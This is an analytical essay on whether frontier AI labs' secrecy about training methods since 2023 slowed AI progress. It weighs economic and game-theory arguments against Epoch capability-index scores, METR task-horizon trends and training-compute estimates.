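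If a lab publishes a method that saves money, competitors can make the same saving, and competition passes much of it on to customers. If the lab keeps the method private, the discovery spreads more slowly, but the lab can sell a better model than anyone else and spend the profits on researchers and chips to make more discoveries. Investors may also put up more money if they expect the lab to keep its lead.

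Economists have argued along these lines since Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, applied the idea to AI when the large developers still published regularly. A firm with no market power can't capture the value of its ideas, he explained, so a rule that pushed everyone towards openness might reduce research. He also listed reasons why firms would go on doing research they had to share:

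- A firm needs research experience of its own to understand and use other people's results.
- Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even after publishing.
- The inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it finds a way to reach more of its ore.
- Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because it builds their reputations.

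Anyone can read about a better way to train a huge model, but only a few companies can afford a training cluster large enough to use it.

Bostrom concluded that a general rule could speed progress up or slow it down, whereas a single developer that chose to share more would probably speed it up. The secrecy tax concerns all the labs, so it is closer to the case he found ambiguous. The patent evidence doesn't settle the question either. Companies spent slightly more on research after the American law made them publish earlier, but they could still get a legal monopoly on what they had disclosed. A lab that published its training methods without patenting them would keep only its head start.

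The invented growth rates used earlier show roughly how strong the incentive would have to be. In that example, efficiency grows twofold a year under secrecy and threefold with publication, while compute grows sixfold. For secrecy not to slow overall progress, publication would have to hold compute growth down to fourfold. After three years, the publishing labs would have 64 times their original compute instead of 216 times, so the prospect of exclusive profits would have to account for more than two-thirds of the compute in use under secrecy. That seems to me too much to expect of one motive among several, given that labs were already building much larger models while they published. A weaker incentive could still offset part of the efficiency growth lost to secrecy.

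This argument is in some tension with the claim that secrets leak. If a method reaches competitors within weeks, keeping it secret does little harm to the field, but its inventor also earns little from it. A lead of several months might be long enough to make money without holding everyone else up for long.

### A model in which sharing slows the labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a stronger conclusion with a different method, a game-theory model in which labs that share everything choose to slow down.

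The model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning it.

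Each lab weighs the danger it could avoid by taking another month against what the month would cost it. Gan adds up the monthly risk over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, and writes V for the amount by which one more month of delay reduces it. When labs keep their findings private, they settle on a speed where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The term Nr appears because a lab that slows down bears the full loss from its delay but removes only its own third of the industry's hazard. The other term reflects the incentive to win the prize. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the right-hand side is about 0.083.

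Now suppose every lab publishes its findings at once, so that all three work from the same frontier. Nobody can get ahead, and the prize no longer rewards speed. Any lab's research now moves the whole industry, so its effect on the shared hazard and its effect on everyone's arrival date shrink in the same proportion. If z is the average research share, a small increase in one lab's research changes the logarithm of its payoff by

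(1/N) × [−H′(z) + rτ(z)]

where H′ is the hazard that more research adds and τ is the number of months it saves. A lab stops adding research when the bracket is zero. Since V is H′ divided by τ, that happens where V = r, or 0.0025. The labs will now accept a month's delay for about a thirtieth of the safety benefit they demanded before.

| | V at which labs stop speeding up | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
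|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, prize rewards speed | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, prize ignores speed | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Findings shared at once | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If this result applied to the years since 2022, the secrecy tax would be negative, because publication would have slowed the frontier. But the result depends on labs holding back because they fear a shared catastrophe. Without that hazard, H′ is zero and the bracket is always positive, so labs would put as much compute as they could into research whether or not they shared.

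Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs and assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. The labs therefore lose no income when they nearly stop research, and keeping a method secret can't pay for more chips. The exclusive-returns argument enters the model only through the prize.

Sharing also doesn't make research more productive in Gan's model. The model counts the labs' pooled effort as their average, so they gain nothing from avoiding duplicate work or combining ideas. Adding those benefits wouldn't change the result, because labs that care only about timing and risk would respond by doing less research until they were back at the speed where V = r. A real lab competing for customers would be more likely to use the benefits to go faster.

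Gan also notes that part of the race returns if labs delay publishing or keep some research private. That may be why GPT-3's detailed paper did not stop Google and DeepMind from building larger models over the next two years.

The numbers in the table come from an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, coordinated labs would still spend under 1% of their compute on research. The direction of the result is therefore less sensitive to these assumptions than the exact figures are. But the result concerns a stage of AI development that had not begun when the labs stopped publishing, so it is weak evidence about what happened from 2023 to 2026.

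### Why the trends may not reveal the cost

A reader could find both cases unconvincing and conclude that nobody can measure the effect of secrecy from trends in AI progress. Each of the problems below would make the measurement harder, and some make the others worse.

Secrecy increased gradually, so no single date separates an open period from a secretive one. Suppose that yearly efficiency growth fell steadily, on a logarithmic scale, from threefold at the start of 2021 to twofold at the end of 2024. Comparing the two years before January 2023 with the two years after would show a fall from about 2.7-fold to 2.2-fold, which is only half of the real fall.

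The effects of secrecy would also take time to appear. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 in 2022, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, so its researchers had designed it while other labs were still publishing. If a lab needs a year or two to turn a new method into a released model, the first models to suffer much would have appeared in 2024 or 2025. A flat stretch in 2023 and early 2024 would therefore be a little early for secrecy to explain. Aschenbrenner's account of computing suggests another cause, that each model after GPT-3 needed a new and much larger cluster.

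A comparison group would help, like the European twins that Hegde and colleagues used. The equivalent for AI would be a similar field that stayed open, and the effect of secrecy would be

(change in the secretive field) − (change in the open field)

No field makes a good comparison. The ImageNet figures stop in 2021, before most of the shift to secrecy. Developers of open-weight models disclose less about training than the word "open" suggests, and the Chinese ones also face American restrictions on buying chips. Secrecy at OpenAI or Google also affects open-weight developers, because it leaves them less published research to learn from. If secrecy slowed both groups equally, comparing them would show no effect.

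Meanwhile, other things were speeding AI up. ChatGPT brought in money from the end of 2022, and developers bought more and faster chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Reasoning models then arrived in September 2024, just when a delayed effect of secrecy might have started to show. A statistician would normally try to hold investment constant, but if secrecy attracted some of that investment, doing so would leave out one of secrecy's benefits and overstate how much secrecy slowed progress.

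Finally, the labs withheld much of the data needed to measure how much secrecy slowed progress. Figures for training compute are missing, and Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that there are also too few public figures on post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run and produces reasoning models. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

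Some estimates are closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that work out to roughly threefold to fourfold a year. But each is a single rate, so their agreement doesn't show whether growth sped up or slowed.

If the errors were the same every year, they would largely cancel in a comparison of earlier and later growth, but secrecy makes that unlikely. Ho says that one of his papers assumed all labs had equally good methods and data at any given time, and that by one critic's analysis this could have made his estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high. The assumption was always false, but it becomes less accurate when labs stop sharing methods. The sample may also have changed. According to Gundlach in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, most data on algorithmic progress come from analysing papers, and the leading labs now publish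 fewer useful ones. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by retraining older designs, but they can only test methods they know about.

These problems could easily hide a delay of a few months, but probably not one of several years. Some evidence is also less affected by the missing data. For example, anyone can observe how long competitors take to match a new model without knowing how much compute either lab used.

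### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on four factual points.

| | Secrecy slowed the frontier | Secrecy cost little | The trends cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the curves bend after early 2023? | Yes, unless compute grew faster than before | No, apart from a temporary lull | Either result has several possible causes |
| Did efficiency gains weaken? | Yes, because labs had less to build on | No, because labs spent more on finding new methods | The estimates are too uncertain to reveal a moderate change |
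| Did methods really stay secret? | Yes, for long enough to hold other labs back | They leaked, or other labs soon found them independently | Outsiders can see when a competitor catches up, but often not how |
| Did larger inputs hide a loss? | Yes, extra chips and researchers made up for it | There was little to hide, and secrecy helped to pay for the inputs | Nobody knows how fast inputs would have grown with publication |

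The trend in efficiency gains needs to be read together with how quickly methods spread. If gains weakened even though methods spread within weeks, secrecy probably wasn't the cause, and researchers may have run out of easy improvements. If gains held up even though methods stayed secret, labs may have made the same discoveries separately, or hired enough people to make up for what they couldn't read. If they relied on extra hiring, secrecy would have caused a loss even with a steady efficiency trend, because the same researchers could have achieved more with publication.

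## Benchmark scores and task lengths before and after March 2023

Most arguments about the pace of AI rely on Epoch AI's combined benchmark score and the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Both measures show fast progress at the frontier since GPT-4, with a pause of about a year right after its release but no lasting slowdown after labs stopped publishing model details. Both have very little data from before 2023, so it is hard to say how fast the frontier was moving while labs still published those details.

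### How Epoch combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Weak models all score close to zero and strong ones close to 100%, so a benchmark can only rank the models in between. Epoch AI points out that models pass through this middle range too quickly for any one benchmark to show a long-run trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joins about 40 benchmarks together. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch produced with researchers at Google DeepMind. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores climb as ability rises. Leaving aside lucky guesses, a model's expected score is

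1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch collects models' scores and estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.2.

| Model's ability | Easier test (difficulty 130) | Harder test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |

The middle model links the two tests because it took both. Given the slopes, its scores of 88% and 12% imply that one test is 20 points harder than the other. Epoch can then compare an old model that took only the easier test with a new one that took only the harder test. A comparison between 2023 and 2026 depends on a long chain of such links, and an error in any of them can affect the result.

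The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Every other score can change when Epoch refits the index. In the example above, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by about seven, whatever its starting score. A straight line on an ECI chart therefore means that the odds grow by the same factor each year. It doesn't necessarily mean that each point took the same amount of research.

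### How METR measures task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It also pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

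METR fits a separate curve for each model. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) uses an equation that amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% ones, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks.

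Actual results vary more from task to task than the curve implies. GPT-5 has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a capable new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

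### Epoch's three analyses

Epoch has looked for a change of pace in its index three times, using different data and methods.

The first analysis covers December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on release and fitted two straight lines joined at a single break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with the frontier rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the models, 90% of the estimates fell between 6 and 11 points for the earlier rate and between 13 and 18 for the later one. The acceleration is therefore fairly secure, but its date is uncertain, since the interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The same method showed a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

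This is evidence against a lasting slowdown. However, the fit has only one break, so it could hardly reveal a slowdown in 2023 followed by a speed-up in 2024, which would take two. The fit's line before the break also covers both about 15 months of relative openness and 13 months of secrecy, so its slope of 8.3 points a year doesn't measure how fast the frontier moved when labs published model details.

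Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curve shapes on four measures. These are the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The shapes were a single straight line, two unconnected lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), a line that could break at any date, and five curves that steepen over time. Epoch fitted each shape to the early data, checked its predictions against later models, then added the next model and repeated. It judged the shapes mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

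On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that labs have not targeted with reinforcement learning.

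WeirdML provides only limited evidence on secrecy, even though the new training methods affected it least. Its trend stayed steady, whereas it should have bent downwards if withheld methods had made each year's progress slower than the last. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models arrived, so they begin after labs had stopped publishing and can't show whether progress was faster in 2021 or 2022. Epoch also warns that there are too few data points to reveal a break reliably.

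The April analysis was also looking for acceleration, and five of the eight shapes were designed in a way that ruled out a slowdown. Apart from one GPT-3.5 score from March 2022, nearly all the ECI data came from 2023 or later, so Epoch was mostly comparing an early period of secrecy with a later one.

In its third analysis, which uses the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The lower figure is consistent with the 8.3 from the first analysis, which also included the jump from the models of 2021 and 2022 to GPT-4.

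The reasoning models' line also starts almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the frontier had stayed on the non-reasoning line, it would have reached about 146 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September trend line gives about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval that ends at 174, so the new score is at the top of the expected range. The pace was not falling in late 2026, but by then AI was doing a good deal of the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra describes a METR study which found that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in a year, mostly because of AI's contribution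 to the research.

### How fast was the frontier moving before GPT-4?

None of the three analyses compares the years when labs published model details with the years after they stopped, so the best available check is to compare them directly using Epoch's scores. The first three rows below use the extended data from Epoch's first analysis. The other rows use the September 2026 data, with the November score for Claude Fable 5.2.

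| Period | From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to March 2023 | InstructGPT | GPT-4 | 21.2 | 19 |
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM | GPT-4 | 16.8 | 13 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 7.2 | 7 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.4 | 1 |
| April 2024 to February 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.5 | 10.0 | 11 |
| March 2023 to November 2026 | GPT-4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 47.8 | 13 |

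The frontier has risen by about 13 points a year since GPT-4. Before that, it rose by 7, 13 or 19 points a year depending on the starting model, and there is a case for each choice. GLaM set the record in December 2021, but Google never released it. If only released models count, the starting point would be InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with human feedback. Starting with GPT-3.5 covers exactly one year but leaves out the large jump that GPT-3.5 made.

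Whether progress slowed depends on which estimate of the earlier pace is used. If the frontier was rising by 7 points a year before labs stopped publishing model details, its pace has nearly doubled since. If it was rising by 13, the pace has not changed. If it was rising by 19, the pace has dropped by about a third, which is the slowdown that the low end of Chollet's estimate would require.

The scores are also too uncertain to show whether progress slowed. Epoch's 90% intervals are 80 to 112 for InstructGPT, 89 to 116 for GLaM and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. To include models from before 2023, Epoch had to accept some with as few as three benchmark results, which its standard index leaves out. Even then, only two models from 2019 and 2020 qualified, so the extended data start at the end of 2021. An error in GPT-4's score would change every estimate in the table that starts or ends with it.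 If its true score were at the bottom of its interval, at about 121, the pace from GLaM to GPT-4 would fall to 9 points a year and the pace since would rise to between 14 and 15.

When Epoch refits its index, old scores can move by more than some of the changes being measured. The score of Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, rose from 119.1 to 122.6 between Epoch's first analysis and the September 2026 data. The model had not changed, but Epoch had more results and a different set of models to compare it with. That 3.5-point rise is more than twice what the frontier gained in the 13 months after GPT-4's release. GPT-4's own score moved by only 0.4 points.

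### Seven months and 129 days

METR's measurements go back further, to GPT-2 in 2019. Its original paper found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks to estimate a doubling time of 131 days since the start of 2023. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* reports that METR's results file, with models up to April 2026, gives about 129 days. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year.

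The seven-month figure covers the whole period, including the fast years since 2023, so comparing it with the other figure doesn't show that progress sped up a lot once labs became secretive. Excluding those years wouldn't be enough to fix the comparison, because METR also changed its tasks between the two estimates.

METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and none from before 2023. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for two newer models, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, by 11%. These revisions made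 the trend since 2023 steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

The average doubling times below, calculated between two pairs of individual models, show how much this matters. GPT-3 has a horizon only on the old tasks (0.15 minutes, or 9 seconds), so the right-hand column has to mix the two task sets.

| | All models on the old tasks | GPT-3 on the old tasks, the others on the new |
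|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 198 days | 225 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 171 days | 151 days |

Measured on the same tasks throughout (left-hand column), horizons grew about 16% faster after GPT-4 than before it. Mixing the two task sets triples the apparent acceleration, to almost 50%. The same-task comparison is fairer, and it shows much the same pace before and after, though each figure depends on just two models. Starting from GPT-2 instead of GPT-3 makes the earlier doubling time 173 days and removes almost all of the difference. But METR's confidence interval for GPT-2 runs from practically zero to 8 seconds, so that estimate is weak evidence by itself.

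A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

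Frontier models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the old tasks, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 30 minutes. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 therefore reflects which tasks METR happened to have. The tasks can't explain all of it, because growth continued after models passed the easy stretch. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 30 minutes to almost five hours in 13 months, doubling every four months.

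Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could also change the doubling time.

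### The year after GPT-4

The best candidate for a slowdown is the year after GPT-4. In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2. No model beat it until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. GPT-4 Turbo reached 127.6 that April. At the rate in Epoch's first analysis, 8.3 points a year, the top score would have risen about nine points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release.

METR's time horizons also stalled. On the old tasks, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, 8.6 minutes for a November 2023 version, and 6.6 minutes for the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. On the new tasks, the original and the November 2023 version both have horizons of about three and a half minutes. Given Fithian's result, horizons this short should have been the easiest to extend, so the stall is more significant than it looks.

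Measurement error may explain part of the pause. Epoch's intervals are 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 123.0 to 128.8 for GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval and GPT-4 Turbo's at the top, the frontier would have gained eight points, close to its ordinary pace. Such large errors in opposite directions are unlikely, however, and METR found the same pause with its own tasks. The pause was probably real, though perhaps less complete than the scores suggest.

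Secrecy is a poor explanation for most of the slowdown. OpenAI knew how it had built GPT-4, yet it released nothing much better for more than a year. Its June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4 points lower than the March version. Other labs were also withholding their methods from OpenAI, but their best models in 2023 were well behind OpenAI's.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.2 |
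| PaLM 2-L (Google) | May 2023 | 114.7 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 119.5 |
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 113.6 |
| Claude Instant (Anthropic) | August 2023 | 121.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 116.9 |

A lab that is behind can still have useful ideas, but OpenAI probably had less to gain from its rivals than they had from it.

Secrecy could more plausibly have delayed OpenAI's rivals. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's technical details in March 2023, Anthropic or Google might have matched the model by the autumn and passed it before the end of the year, raising the frontier a few months earlier. But this would explain only part of the pause, since a rival with those details would still have needed time to assemble the chips and data, train a model and test it.

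GPT-4's lead explains more. Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models passes through 123 in mid-March 2023, so GPT-4 was about 3 points above it, or half a year ahead. By April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was about 2 points below the line, or four months behind. Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so some were bound to fall above it and others below. Still, when a lab releases a model half a year ahead of the trend, the frontier can stay flat for half a year without any lab slowing down. The other labs had not slowed down. Anthropic, for example, gained 7 points in under eight months between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus.

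There was also a pause before GPT-4. In Epoch's extended data, GPT-3.5 set a record of 118.6 in March 2022 that stood for a year, even though Google and DeepMind published detailed papers about PaLM and Chinchilla that spring. So the frontier made one large jump, in March 2023, with no new record for about a year before or after it. GPT-3.5's score is uncertain, and OpenAI had a finished but unreleased GPT-4 for the last part of 2022. Even so, a year without a new record wasn't unusual enough at the time to need a special cause.

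Such pauses would be expected if each large jump needs a new and much bigger cluster, as Aschenbrenner's account of computing suggests. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the frontier to 130 in June 2024, took roughly 2.7 × 10^25, judging by what Anthropic's chief executive has said about its cost. That is well within the margin of error of the GPT-4 estimate, so the model that did most to end the pause probably didn't use much more compute. A chip shortage would lengthen the wait between generations, but benchmark scores can't distinguish that delay from the normal time it takes to build a cluster. The growth of training compute is better evidence of whether there was a shortage.

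The frontier caught up in 2024 and 2025, which also counts against secrecy as the cause of the slowdown. If secrecy had caused delays that compounded, the pace should have stayed slow through both years. A period of catching up should follow a wait for chips or an unusually long lead. Non-reasoning models gained 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025, a rate of 11 points a year, so Epoch's average of 6 points for these models combines a year of almost no progress with a year of fast progress. The acceleration started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before the first reasoning model, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out within two weeks of it, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

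If the time horizon on METR's old tasks had doubled every seven months from GPT-4 onwards, it would have reached 24 minutes by June 2024 and 64 minutes by April 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes in June 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 91 in April 2025. Frontier models took about two years to return to the old trend and have been above it since.

This evidence doesn't rule out a small slowdown from secrecy. The catch-up began in the same year that labs started using reinforcement learning more heavily, and the rise was so rapid that a delay of a few months could easily go unnoticed.

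### Mathematics, code and everything else

The acceleration may also be concentrated in a few fields. Epoch's three accelerating measures all draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so labs can use reinforcement learning to train models on enormous numbers of problems. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers. If so, an average across benchmarks would overstate how much models have improved in general.

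METR's latest update, published in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, shows the same pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes two tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

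Labs' own data on everyday work also show shorter task horizons than the benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is mainly arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. A gap that large shows that benchmark horizons don't carry over to messy work, but if the gap were constant, the trend would be the same. Naam reports that the gap widened for OpenAI between June and October 2026, though that is a short period.

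Even among checkable tasks, METR is running out of hard ones. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

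METR's estimates at the longest task lengths depend heavily on small choices of method. METR found that leaving out its publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about seven hours, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them. Fitting other, equally reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR or an outside expert had estimated how long the rest would take. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, objected that METR had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which most frontier progress took place in 2025.

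Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The evidence on whether secrecy slowed progress is weak before 2023, because there are too few scores, and by 2026, because there are too few tasks that the best models can't do. It is strongest for 2023 to 2025, which lie entirely within the secretive period.

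Tests of judgement have an even shorter history. Nobody gave METR's new open-ended tasks to GPT-3 or PaLM, so if secrecy has mainly slowed progress in abilities that reinforcement learning can't easily train, neither the ECI nor the time horizon would show it.

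## Training compute and spending since GPT-3

The largest training runs kept growing after labs stopped publishing model details. Outside estimates imply that the compute used in these runs has grown three- to fourfold a year since GPT-4, slightly slower than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But until at least mid-2025, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. If withholding methods slowed progress in those years, larger training runs did little to offset the slowdown. The labs' total spending on compute rose three- or fourfold a year, and most of it went to things other than final training runs.

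### Estimating compute that labs don't disclose

When a lab discloses a model's parameters and training data, anyone can work out its training compute. To predict a token, the model multiplies and adds about once for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

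Multiplying 6 by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, in line with the 3.1 × 10^23 that OpenAI disclosed. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, explains what to do when a lab withholds those figures. One method is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice, usually 30% to 50%. OpenAI said it used roughly 2,500 days of chip time to train the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% of top speed, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% it would be 1.35 × 10^22, so estimates across the usual range differ by less than a factor of two. The method is much less reliable when outsiders also have to guess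 how many chips the lab used and for how long.

Training cost gives a cruder estimate of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The final run cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 26 September 2025, which works out to about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a post of his quoted in Willison (2025). At $30 million and the same price per FLOP, it would have taken about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly one and a half times the estimate for GPT-4.

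As a fallback, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. Because these estimates depend on benchmark scores, Epoch advises excluding them from analyses of how scores depend on compute.

Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they could be.

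| Grade | 90% range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times either way | The lab discloses the figures, or full details of the hardware |
| Likely | Within 10 times | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the precision of the arithmetic |
| Speculative | Within 31 times | Most of the inputs are plausible ranges, as with GPT-4 |

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch's confidence grade for a model reflects whichever of its compute, parameters and data is least certain, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade suggests.

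### Growth before and after GPT-4

GPT-4 came out 2.8 years after GPT-3 and used an estimated 68 times as much training compute, which implies growth of about 4.5 times per year (68^(1/2.8)). If the estimate for GPT-4 is off by up to a factor of three, the true rate is between 3.0 and 6.7. Epoch's full speculative range gives a rate between 1.3 and 15.

The same calculation from GPT-4 onwards gives lower rates.

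| Period | Compute at the end (FLOP) | Years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 | 4.5× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.0 | 3.2× |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 2.3 | 3.9× |
| GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 10^27 | 3.1 | 3.5× |

The later figures are all uncertain. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports one claim of 10^27 FLOP for xAI's biggest run and other estimates closer to 10^26.

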